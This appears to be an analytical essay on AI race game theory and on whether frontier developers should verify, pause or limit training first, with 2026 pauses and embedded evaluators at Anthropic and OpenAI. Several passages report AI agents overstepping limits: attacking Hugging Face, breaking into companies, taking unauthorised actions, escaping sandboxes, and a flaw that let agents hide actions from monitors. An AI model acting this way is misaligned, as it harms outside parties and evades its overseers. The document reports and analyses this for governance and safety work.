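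More powerful instruments may not solve the problem. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that technologies that improve monitoring can also improve espionage, which makes some agreements harder to reach. A sensor that raised d from 0.5 to 0.8 but tripled the value of the leaked secrets could leave A and B further from a deal. Sealed clusters that release only a verdict are more promising because they aim to raise d without exposing information the verifier doesn't need, so it makes sense to work on them before rival states negotiate the last and most intrusive steps.

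### When knowing more makes a race worse

Verification can also reveal how close the rivals are in capability. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how many safety precautions to take, and its score is its capability minus those precautions. The team with the highest score wins, and the fewer precautions it took, the more likely a disaster is.

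Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when each team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster, and capabilities vary over a range twice as wide as the range of precautions:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to stay in the race. When every team's capability is public, the leader cuts precautions if a rival is close behind. The percentages are useless as forecasts, but the pattern matters because a chip register or a shared test score partly reveals how the competitors rank.

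*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the model to allow for luck, so the stronger state no longer always wins. States that see each other's capabilities may then find a large gap between them and compete less. In this version, public information is more dangerous than private information only in highly decisive races, where a small lead nearly guarantees victory. Developers who believe that recursive self-improvement will let the winner pull away believe they are in that kind of race.

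Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find instead that transparency helps. In their model, two firms can each change speed at any time, and a hidden internal model becomes visible only after a delay. A longer delay makes secret racing more tempting, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. At moderate risk, the firms can sustain a safe pace only if the delay is short enough.

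The results differ largely because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a breach. They can keep to a safe pace for as long as they see their rival doing so. Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once and can use information about a rival only to decide how hard to compete. Information about capability is therefore most dangerous before a limit exists, a drawback of putting verification first that its supporters may overlook. A and B could reduce this risk by building and testing the instruments early but exchanging detailed capability data only when a limit takes effect.

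### How the size of the danger changes the game

In the illustration so far, a developer whose rival complies is always tempted to cheat. Whether this is true depends on how much danger racing creates. Suppose each developer that races adds a danger that lowers each developer's payoff by h. Compared with mutual racing, restraint by one developer then reduces each developer's loss from this danger by h, and restraint by both reduces it by 2h.

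| Cost of the added danger (h) | Both restrained | Cheating on a restrained rival | Restrained alone | What restraint requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | −8 | d of at least 0.6, and trust |
| 4 | 12 | 14 | −4 | d of at least 0.14, and trust |
| 7 | 18 | 17 | −1 | Trust alone, with p of at least 0.5 |
| 10 | 24 | 20 | 2 | Nothing |

At h = 7, neither developer wants to cheat on a rival that complies, but each still fears being the only one to stop. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Verification helps here by reassuring honest parties, and a visible first move by one developer may be enough to reassure the other. At h = 10, a developer does better by stopping, whatever its rival does, so the order of steps hardly matters.

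Fudenberg and Koh find three similar regions in their more elaborate model. When risk is low, firms can't sustain a safe pace. At intermediate risk, both mutual racing and mutual pacing are stable, though the firms prefer pacing. Above a higher threshold, permanent racing is no longer stable, because the leader gains by slowing down temporarily even if its rival never does.

In their example from the intermediate region, whether limit first makes sense for a firm with a small lead depends on what its rival does next. The leader slows to a safe pace while the rival catches up. If the rival then slows too, both continue safely. If the rival keeps racing, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit flow by slowing, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once. The difference is only 1.5 per cent, but it is enough to make a profit-maximising firm race if it expects its rival to race.

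Estimates of h depend on the model used as well as on the facts. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race between states as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state always has an incentive to cheat. It measures a state's security as its own capability minus a weighted measure of its rival's, because it treats domination by a rival as an immediate threat and misaligned AI as a later one. By this measure, a state that pauses alone always becomes less secure. But the formula has no term for a shared disaster, so equal restraint by both makes a state more secure only if it gives more weight to its rival's capability than to its own.

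*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) includes the risk of disaster and is more hopeful that self-interest can sustain a pause. If the outcome is safe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W. Racing lowers safety to 0.85. If 0.85 is the chance of a safe outcome and a disaster is worth nothing, even certain victory is worth only 0.85 to a country that races. Two evenly matched countries that both pause expect 1 − W/2 each, so neither would want to break the pause if W were below 0.3. Someone who expects the winner to take nearly everything would set W close to 1 and reach the opposite conclusion. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing may be more dangerous than it looks because it leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability and draws staff and computers away from that research.

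A and B may also disagree about the danger. If A believes that h is 7 and B believes that it is 0, A has no wish to cheat, but B will comply only if d is at least 0.6. The parties therefore have to design verification for whichever of them is less worried. Evidence that changes B's mind could help as much as better inspections. If B came to believe that h was 4, the d needed for it to comply would fall from 0.6 to 0.14. B might also be persuaded by a concession, since one worth 3 that lasted only as long as B complied would lower the threshold from 0.6 to 0.3.

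### More rivals and unequal leads

Most of these models have two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also makes them symmetric, and acknowledges that the real race may also include private companies and smaller states. Extra players make trust harder to sustain. If A has four rivals, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all four comply is only 41 per cent. At d = 0.8, A needs that chance to be 44 per cent, so it would refuse an agreement with all four even though it would accept one with any of them alone. An agreement that allows for one small defector, or punishes only the violator, partly avoids this problem.

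A lead over its rival may make it easier for the leading developer to limit training first. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to overtake a leader that has stopped, because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes. A 12-month pause by the leader alone reduces the simulated chance of a global catastrophe from 80 per cent to 29 per cent, compared with 27 per cent when both pause. The leader gets most of the safety benefit without waiting for an agreement, but it has no lead left when the pause ends.

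These figures depend heavily on their inputs. Gan took the six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time from an AI Futures Project scenario, and assumed that the danger ends for everyone when one country reaches the most advanced level. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it from cheating on an agreement would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

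The weaker party may see an equal limit as a way to make its inferiority permanent. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the follower keeps racing until it draws level, and both firms slow down only after that. A leader that regards its rival as dangerous is unlikely to wait for it to catch up. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a different bargain, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. The leader can keep its advantage in the restricted technology, and the laggard has something to lose if it cheats. The leader can also share its discoveries in stages, checking before each release that the laggard has kept its side of the bargain.

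## Developers that limit themselves before their rivals

Limiting first is the only one of the three orders that does not need anyone else's consent. A developer can postpone a training run the day its managers decide to, whereas an inspection system takes months or years to build and a staged exchange needs a partner. The developer can use the extra time for safety work even if every rival continues training. Giving up part of its lead is also evidence that it believes its own warnings, although rivals can rely on that evidence only if they could probably catch the developer cheating later. The larger hope is that other developers will then limit themselves too.

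Amodei calls his version of this hope the Race to the Top. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says a few such messages almost always make other companies much more interested in the practice, and that customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He admits that a leading company sets the most powerful example, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Thezvi likes the recruiting mechanism but suspects it can mislead, because applicants who want to fit in may praise a practice that had little to do with their choice. He also objects that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into a race towards superintelligence at the same time, and considers the practices it offers them as examples far from adequate.

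A company that thinks itself more careful than its rivals has to ask how likely they are to follow. One reader of StanislavKrym's post on Anthropic's delay imagines a company that sees an 80 per cent chance of a good outcome if it builds the technology quickly, but only 60 per cent if a rival does. For that company, stopping alone is a bad bet. Suppose that a slowdown by everyone would raise the chance to 95 per cent, and let r be the probability that rivals follow. Stopping first is then worthwhile if:

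0.95r + 0.6(1 − r) ≥ 0.8

This requires r to be at least 0.57. A delay of a few weeks puts much less at risk than a full stop, so the company could accept worse odds.

### Osgood's rules for going first

Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, worked out how one side might start in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He thought the Cold War powers were trapped because each read the other's moves as hostile, and that one of them could begin to undo this without a treaty. He called his method graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. The side that goes first follows several rules:

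- It announces each step in advance and explains that the step is part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension.
- It invites a reply but does not prescribe one.
- It carries out the step on schedule, whether or not the other side has promised anything.
- It chooses steps that the other side can check, and keeps each one small enough to leave its own defences intact.
- It continues for some time without a reply, takes larger steps if replies come, and responds in proportion if the other side exploits it.

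Developer A could apply these rules by announcing in March that it would idle half of its largest cluster for two weeks in April. It would let outsiders watch the power meters and invite its rivals to respond however they liked. If Developer B then postponed a training run, A might idle the whole cluster for a month. If no rival had responded after several rounds, A could return to full speed.

Under Osgood's proposal, the superpowers would have kept enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack while they made concessions. The closest thing a developer has to this protection is its lead over rivals, which a few delays could use up.

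Psychologists tested these ideas mostly with repeated versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Svenn Lindskold of Ohio University and his colleagues ran a long series of such experiments in the 1970s and 1980s. Typically, a student played many rounds against what seemed to be another person, but the experimenters had scripted the partner's moves and messages. Under a GRIT script, the partner announced that it meant to cooperate, kept its word and retaliated if the student exploited it. The experimenters compared this with other scripts, such as one in which the partner copied the student's last move.

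Lindskold and Collins reported in 1978 that the GRIT strategy drew more cooperation than the other strategies tested, from both groups and individuals. A later experiment found that it also worked on students who tended to compete. Across the series of experiments, GRIT worked better when the partner using it announced cooperative intentions and repeated its conciliatory acts. Roughly equal power between the two sides protected that partner from exploitation.

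The students had little at stake and saw their partner's move at the end of each round, whereas a rival developer may never learn whether a promised pause took place. The experiments therefore support a developer limiting itself first only where somebody can check that it has done so, as Osgood required.

### Anthropic's promise to halt and its revision

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, an if-then commitment that tied the company's safeguards to what its models could do. If tests showed that a model had a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have certain protections in place before going further. If capabilities outran the safeguards, it would temporarily stop training more powerful models. Work below the threshold would continue, so the promise barely constrained the company until a model crossed it.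 Anthropic ran the tests and judged the results itself. Other leading companies followed with similar policies, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared such commitments to the first version of a product, which a company releases early and then improves. He suggested that critics focus less on thin justifications and more on how often companies revised their policies and whether they resolved the open questions. Revising policies this way may be a good way to learn about risk, but it makes the commitments a weaker signal to rivals. A rival deciding whether to hold back needs to know what the company will do later, and can learn little about that from a policy the company may rewrite.

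In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth AI Safety Level, including the warning signs it would test for, before training a model that needed the third. It later rewrote that commitment. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, but Obsolete found only broad thresholds for the fourth level in the current policy. A spokesperson called the 2023 text outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic had recorded the change in a marked-up copy of the policy but did not highlight it in the main list of changes.

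Anthropic dropped its promise to halt in February 2026, with the third version of its policy. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei estimates that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have such a lead. OpenAI had similarly said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Developers had copied each other's policies, and both companies now made some of their limits depend on what their rivals did.

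Anthropic continued to hold back some releases. It kept Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, from the public between February and June 2026. Amodei has claimed that this "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). But a limit on release does not stop a company from training models or using them internally. An unauthorised group also gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

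### The pauses of summer 2026

The training pauses of 2026 followed accidents. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused some of its training for two weeks, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August.

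OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations but kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the company as saying it wanted more evidence of alignment before proceeding. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its September statement *Path to Astra*. The company says meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examined the attack, but the public account of the pause came from OpenAI.

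Anthropic disclosed at the end of August that it had also paused some training. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, the company paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, where models practise tasks, and suspended some cybersecurity tests. About 150 product engineers had been moving to security work since April. The evidence for this pause also came mainly from Anthropic itself.

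Two rivals paused in the same summer, but any of several pressures could have led both to do so without either responding to the other. Each had its own accident to deal with, and each announced its pause only after it had begun. Nolan adds that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed a letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing development. The two companies that paused had endorsed the letter within hours, and some people in the industry credited it with the pauses. Both were also reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

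### OpenAI's eleven days in September

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, this time halting training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It kept launching products, however, and unveiled GPT-6 Sol two days later, minutes after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5.

OpenAI ended that pause after 11 days, resuming reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it repaired the weaknesses and improved its monitoring before restarting.

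Outsiders could confirm part of this work. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, and a public notice and updated versions have since been released, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a separate review, METR and Redwood had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The Brotli repair shows that OpenAI did some useful security work, but not when it stopped or restarted training.

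OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. A rival that had joined the pause in September and waited for that disclosure before resuming would have lost twice as much time after OpenAI's pause ended as during it. Until the disclosure, other laboratories were as unsure of OpenAI's conduct as it was of theirs. OpenAI gave no figure for how far the pause set it back against its rivals.

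OpenAI also halted the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because of its researchers' safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. This probably cost the company sales, but it did not by itself prevent OpenAI from training a successor. Freedom Bunker reports that, according to people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic, both companies have unreleased models far more capable than anything they have shipped. If so, outsiders cannot tell from either company's products how much it has slowed.

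### Anthropic's postponed run

The delay Anthropic announced on 30 November is different because, by the company's account, no incident prompted it. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. The company will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then.

Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company has moved dozens of people from training and inference teams to security, alignment and monitoring, and is moving well over 100 more. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues and put off the general release of some frontier models until it can detect misuse better. Separately, it has introduced a 14-day wait before a new model can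 be used to help improve its successors. The company still released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, in the same month that the postponed run was due to start.

Outsiders can't see the original start date or the restart, and Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are good enough. Anthropic had already said in the prospectus it filed on 26 October that it had recently chosen to delay pre-training a new model for more than a month, and it listed this among the risks to investors. Five weeks later, with its shares on the market, it presented the delay as an example to the industry. Another critic, quoted by Freedom Bunker, suspects that the company missed its schedule and described the slip as restraint. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training one generation and would have spent these weeks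 on later stages of training anyway.

Anthropic is unlikely to have invented the delay, because a false prospectus would expose it to lawsuits. In the United States, buyers of newly issued shares can sue over a material falsehood without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Another of StanislavKrym's readers adds that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause after such a public announcement. These arguments are weaker against the charge that Anthropic presented an ordinary schedule slip as a deliberate pause, because a company's planned date may have been optimistic from the start, and few employees may know why managers moved it.

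In the prospectus, Anthropic also attributed the delay to wanting stronger protection against the theft of its weights and intellectual property. A company that cared only about profit might postpone a run to protect its most valuable asset, especially just before selling shares, so the delay is weak evidence that Anthropic would restrain itself for safety. The alignment work that Amodei cited in November would be better evidence, but it is harder to check.

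In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators by itself but will otherwise pace its development only if the whole industry does. He also reads Anthropic as saying that it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to improve its own models. This position on pacing is close to the conditional pledge of June, and suggests that the six-week delay may be as far as Anthropic intends to go alone.

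### How much six weeks could cost

Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, given how short he thinks the leads are. The months he names would also fit a delay of 13 weeks, if Anthropic had planned to start on 1 November and starts on 31 January. The table compares both delays with his estimates of the leads, taking the "few months" between US companies as three.

| Lead before the delay | Share lost in 6 weeks | Share lost in 13 weeks |
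|---|---|---|
| 3 months, over a US rival | 46% | 100% |
| 6 months, over Chinese models | 23% | 50% |
| 12 months, over Chinese models | 12% | 25% |

These shares assume that a run which starts six weeks late also finishes six weeks late. It may finish sooner, because research continues in the meantime. If training methods improve at three to six times a year, the rates used earlier, a run that starts six weeks later needs 12 to 19 per cent less compute for the same result. A run planned for 100 days would then take 81 to 88, and Anthropic would recover 12 to 19 of the 42 days of delay. It might recover less if the people it moved to safety work had been improving those methods. During the delay, it can also use the chips for later stages of training or to serve customers.

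Investors' reaction does not show how much delaying training cost Anthropic. Its shares closed up 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But Tech Trenches points out that a major index provider was adding the stock that day, which forced index funds to buy it.

The lead may be smaller than Amodei thinks, at least by some measures. Freedom Bunker reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 4 November, scored 0.6 points below OpenAI's Astra on one index. A single index is weak evidence, and this one excludes both companies' unreleased models.

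### Whether any rival replied

Developers have readily matched each other's words and policies. Several adopted scaling policies after Anthropic did. In September, Altman followed Amodei in endorsing pacing and outside evaluators, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. OpenAI has published its perplexity scores even though they are competitively sensitive, and Microsoft has reported a comparable score. These examples support Amodei's view that a visible practice can spread, but none required a company to leave chips idle.

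There is no clear case of one developer limiting its training because another had. Anthropic's delay came a few weeks after OpenAI's September pause, but Amodei attributed the delay to Anthropic's own standards for alignment and security.

Google is the most useful comparison because it also had an accident. On 18 September, it disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May. Freedom Bunker reports that Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of these ranks first on an index of coding agents. One of its managers had said in September the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

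These releases show that Google did not wait for Anthropic to release its products first. They are weaker evidence about Google's training, since it had probably finished most of the work on those models before Anthropic disclosed its delay on 26 October. If Google did respond, it would start its next large training run later. Outsiders can see neither the planned start date nor the actual one, so a rival could have slowed down without telling anyone.

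The record is also a poor test of Osgood's scheme, because no developer followed his rules. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their summer pauses late, and OpenAI also announced its October restart late. Anthropic's delay came closest, since the company disclosed it before November, but only as a warning to investors. It did not invite rivals to do the same, and it offered no way to check the delay. The lack of a matching pause therefore does not show that an announced, checkable pause would fail. It still weakens the claim that a developer can count on others to follow its example, and a company that goes first today should plan as though they will not.

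Anthropic could run a better test without a treaty. Before its next delay, it could show an embedded evaluator the training run's planned start date and let that person report publicly when the run began. It could also name a date for deciding whether to wait longer, and ask Google and OpenAI to postpone something of their own before then. METR's staff were working inside Anthropic when it filed its prospectus, so the company already had outsiders in a position to check.

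## Putting verification in place before any limit

A developer that expects its rivals to keep training has little reason to stop until it can check on them. Anthropic took roughly this view in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026, months before it postponed a run of its own. It wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. It expected that it would "slow down or temporarily pause" if systems existed for checking that others had stopped, and if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

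The case for putting verification first is that one company can achieve little by pausing alone. Anthropic conceded that a laboratory could pause by itself immediately, but thought this "accomplishes much less", because it changes who is in front without starting the wider public deliberation that is missing. Anyone who continued in secret could take the lead. Several well-resourced laboratories in several countries would therefore have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to confirm that the others had stopped.

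Anthropic also wrote that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". This is true of small runs but doubtful for the largest, because their sites use so much power. The comparison is stronger as a point about use, because a silo has only one, while a data centre full of AI chips has many innocent ones. Finding a data centre therefore does not show what it is being used for.

### What the pledge leaves open

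Until its rivals verifiably stop, Anthropic can train as fast as it likes without breaking this conditional pledge. The words "we expect" also make the pledge closer to a forecast than a binding promise. Anthropic did not list the developers that would have to join, say how much proof it would want, or set a date.

By default, the company that made the pledge decides whether its rivals have done enough. Anthropic wrote in the same essay that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but its own pledge specifies none of these. In the earlier illustration, a developer would accept inspectors who would catch 80 per cent of breaches in time if it put the chance of its rival complying at 44 per cent or more. A developer that honestly put the chance at 40 per cent would refuse, and outsiders could not tell it from one that never meant to pause.

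*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), an older proposal, deals with this better by tying the pause to tests for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain work and notifies the others, who pause related work until adequate safeguards are in place. In one version, a single auditor tests the models of several developers, all of which have agreed in advance to pause if any model fails. This establishes both what triggers a pause and who decides whether a model has failed. The paper also cites a survey of 51 experts, 93 per cent of whom thought laboratories should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The principle therefore already had broad support three years ago, at least among those surveyed, but no auditor had the access needed to test the models.

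### How sincere pledges can fail together

Suppose that developers A and B both make Anthropic's pledge and both mean it. There are four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Does A keep its pledge? | Does B keep its pledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | Yes | Yes |
| Only A pauses | Yes | No |
| Only B pauses | No | Yes |
| Neither pauses | Yes | Yes |

If each developer can see what the other is doing, the two pledges together rule out the outcomes in which only one of them pauses. Both developers can still keep their word by both pausing or by both continuing as before. If neither can see the other, no pause is verifiable and the pledges rule out nothing. The pledges therefore need verification to work, but verification alone does not trigger them. One developer still has to pause first, which is the risk the pledge was meant to avoid.

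More developers make this worse. If six have made the pledge and each waits for the other five, one refusal releases everyone.

The remedy is to change the condition to something a rival can do before it pauses. A could promise to stop on 1 March if, by 1 February, B had signed the same promise and admitted inspectors. B could meet that condition while still training, and both would then stop on the same day. Economists call this an assurance contract. Some fundraisers use one, charging donors only if enough others pledge. Anthropic could rewrite its pledge this way without new technology, and it would then be much easier to tell whether the company had kept it.

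### Whether the checks are worth building anyway

One objection is that Anthropic may never have to keep its promise. Until a pause can be verified, nobody can show that the company has broken its word, and it has gained some goodwill without limiting its training. Anthropic answered that its research arm, the Anthropic Institute, would help build the missing verification systems and bring together policymakers, researchers and other companies to discuss them. A conditional pledge is more believable when the developer helps to meet the condition instead of waiting for others to do so.

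Supporters of this order also reply that the means of checking are inexpensive and useful even if no pause follows. Some of the best support for this comes from *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. They were not certain that the benefits of pacing outweighed its drawbacks, but they still recommended that the US government speed up research on verification so that parties who distrust each other could make agreements. Each of their recommendations had to be worth adopting even if automated AI research and its dangers proved unlikely. They also thought that without preparation now, their preferred form of pacing would be impossible later. That form would set thresholds for dangerous automation of AI research and then push companies to move resources away from the riskiest work.

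Verification has already brought some benefits. According to METR's *Updates* page, a METR staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic benefits from knowing about them whatever its rivals do. The cost is also small. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026 for all its work, not just checking companies. At $30,000 a chip, that would buy about 2,400 chips, or 2.4 per cent of the 100,000-chip cluster in the example above.

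The larger drawback is delay. Anthropic noted that the world had taken decades to build the infrastructure and trust behind agreements such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and added, "We don't have that long." By its figures, the length of the tasks that AI can reliably complete has been doubling roughly every four months, and a model from early 2026 managed tasks that take a person 12 hours. If that trend held, the length would reach 96 hours after a year spent setting up the quickest kinds of inspection, and 768 hours, or about 19 working weeks, after two years spent on the slower kinds. Developers that waited for good verification would then be pausing a much more dangerous technology than the one they were worried about.

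The reply is right that governments and companies have good reason to fund verification research now. But the objection to the pledge is largely right, because a rival has little reason to give anyone credit for a conditional pledge until its maker has fixed the conditions.

### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter that some people credited with the summer's pauses, appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. It launched with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A day later, Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories, including Amodei, Pachocki of OpenAI, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Employees of Microsoft, Thinking Machines and the French developer Mistral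 also signed, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*.

The signatories wanted the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development, The Next Web reported. They did not ask for a pause. According to The Decoder's summary of their reasoning, every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not yet exist. This is the case for putting verification first. The request was also vague enough to attract people who disagreed about what should happen next, so a signature shows that someone wants the tools to exist but gives little indication of when they would use them.

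OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. In its statement, which thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future" and offered to contribute to work led by the US government. Unlike Anthropic in June, OpenAI did not say in the statement what it would do once the tools existed.

Axios described the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). If so, verification would have to be good enough to deter cheating. But people who believe what the signatories wrote about losing control of AI may be in a milder trust dilemma, where moderate evidence that others will stop could be enough. They still have to reach agreement with governments and investors who did not sign.

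In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Gordon Goldstein (2026) agreed with the June warning but thought that Anthropic had understated the barriers. He repeated the company's admissions that time is short and that earlier arms control is a poor guide. He added that nobody could enforce a pause without controlling the supply of chips, which would involve Nvidia, AMD, Intel and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. He also pointed out that Anthropic had not mentioned China in discussing how to manage the transition. In his view, China is interested in safeguards mainly as a way to blunt the American lead.

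The point about chips supports starting verification early, since governments could begin registering new chips without a pause. China is the harder problem. Fist and colleagues recommend diplomacy and verification research, but also extending the American lead, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. A Chinese official could fairly ask whether the diplomacy and research are meant to lead to an agreement or to occupy China while the lead grows.

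### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

Some verification began at American companies in the autumn of 2026, although there was no limit on training to verify. In September, Amodei had proposed that every frontier developer admit embedded evaluators, who would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training process and finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other developers.

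Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that METR had started work on these terms. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. UA.News's *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues working on alignment.

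Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can insist on narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute them in public without revealing what it had to remove. These terms took some bargaining. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

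METR's role has changed a good deal. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and described its early work on them as informal pilots or research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements. By 2026, it had access to some evidence unavailable to Anthropic's rivals. Anthropic's February risk report relied heavily on unpublished internal tests, a survey of how staff used the models, and monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. Anthropic shared part of this evidence with METR, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out of the report.

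Anthropic's comparison with bank supervision is useful mainly because it points to differences that Anthropic leaves out. A public authority chooses the bank examiner, can order the bank to change its conduct, and can come back whether or not the bank likes her findings. METR has none of these powers. Its one advantage is that it can publish its findings, whereas bank supervisors usually keep theirs confidential.

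The number of people also differs. In *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, but still preferred the arrangement to having none. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it the best news he had seen all week.

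### OpenAI's narrower version

Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had chosen four organisations for embedded assessments. METR would look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire would study the internal workings of models during training. Transluce explained in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it would spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Apollo Research wrote in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it would send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors.

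The table sets Apollo's terms beside METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 6 | 6 |
| Duration | Continuing | 4 months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models subvert controls, and whether anyone would notice |
| Contact with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must be involved before substantive talks with others |
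| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential material, but not merely because it is unfavourable |

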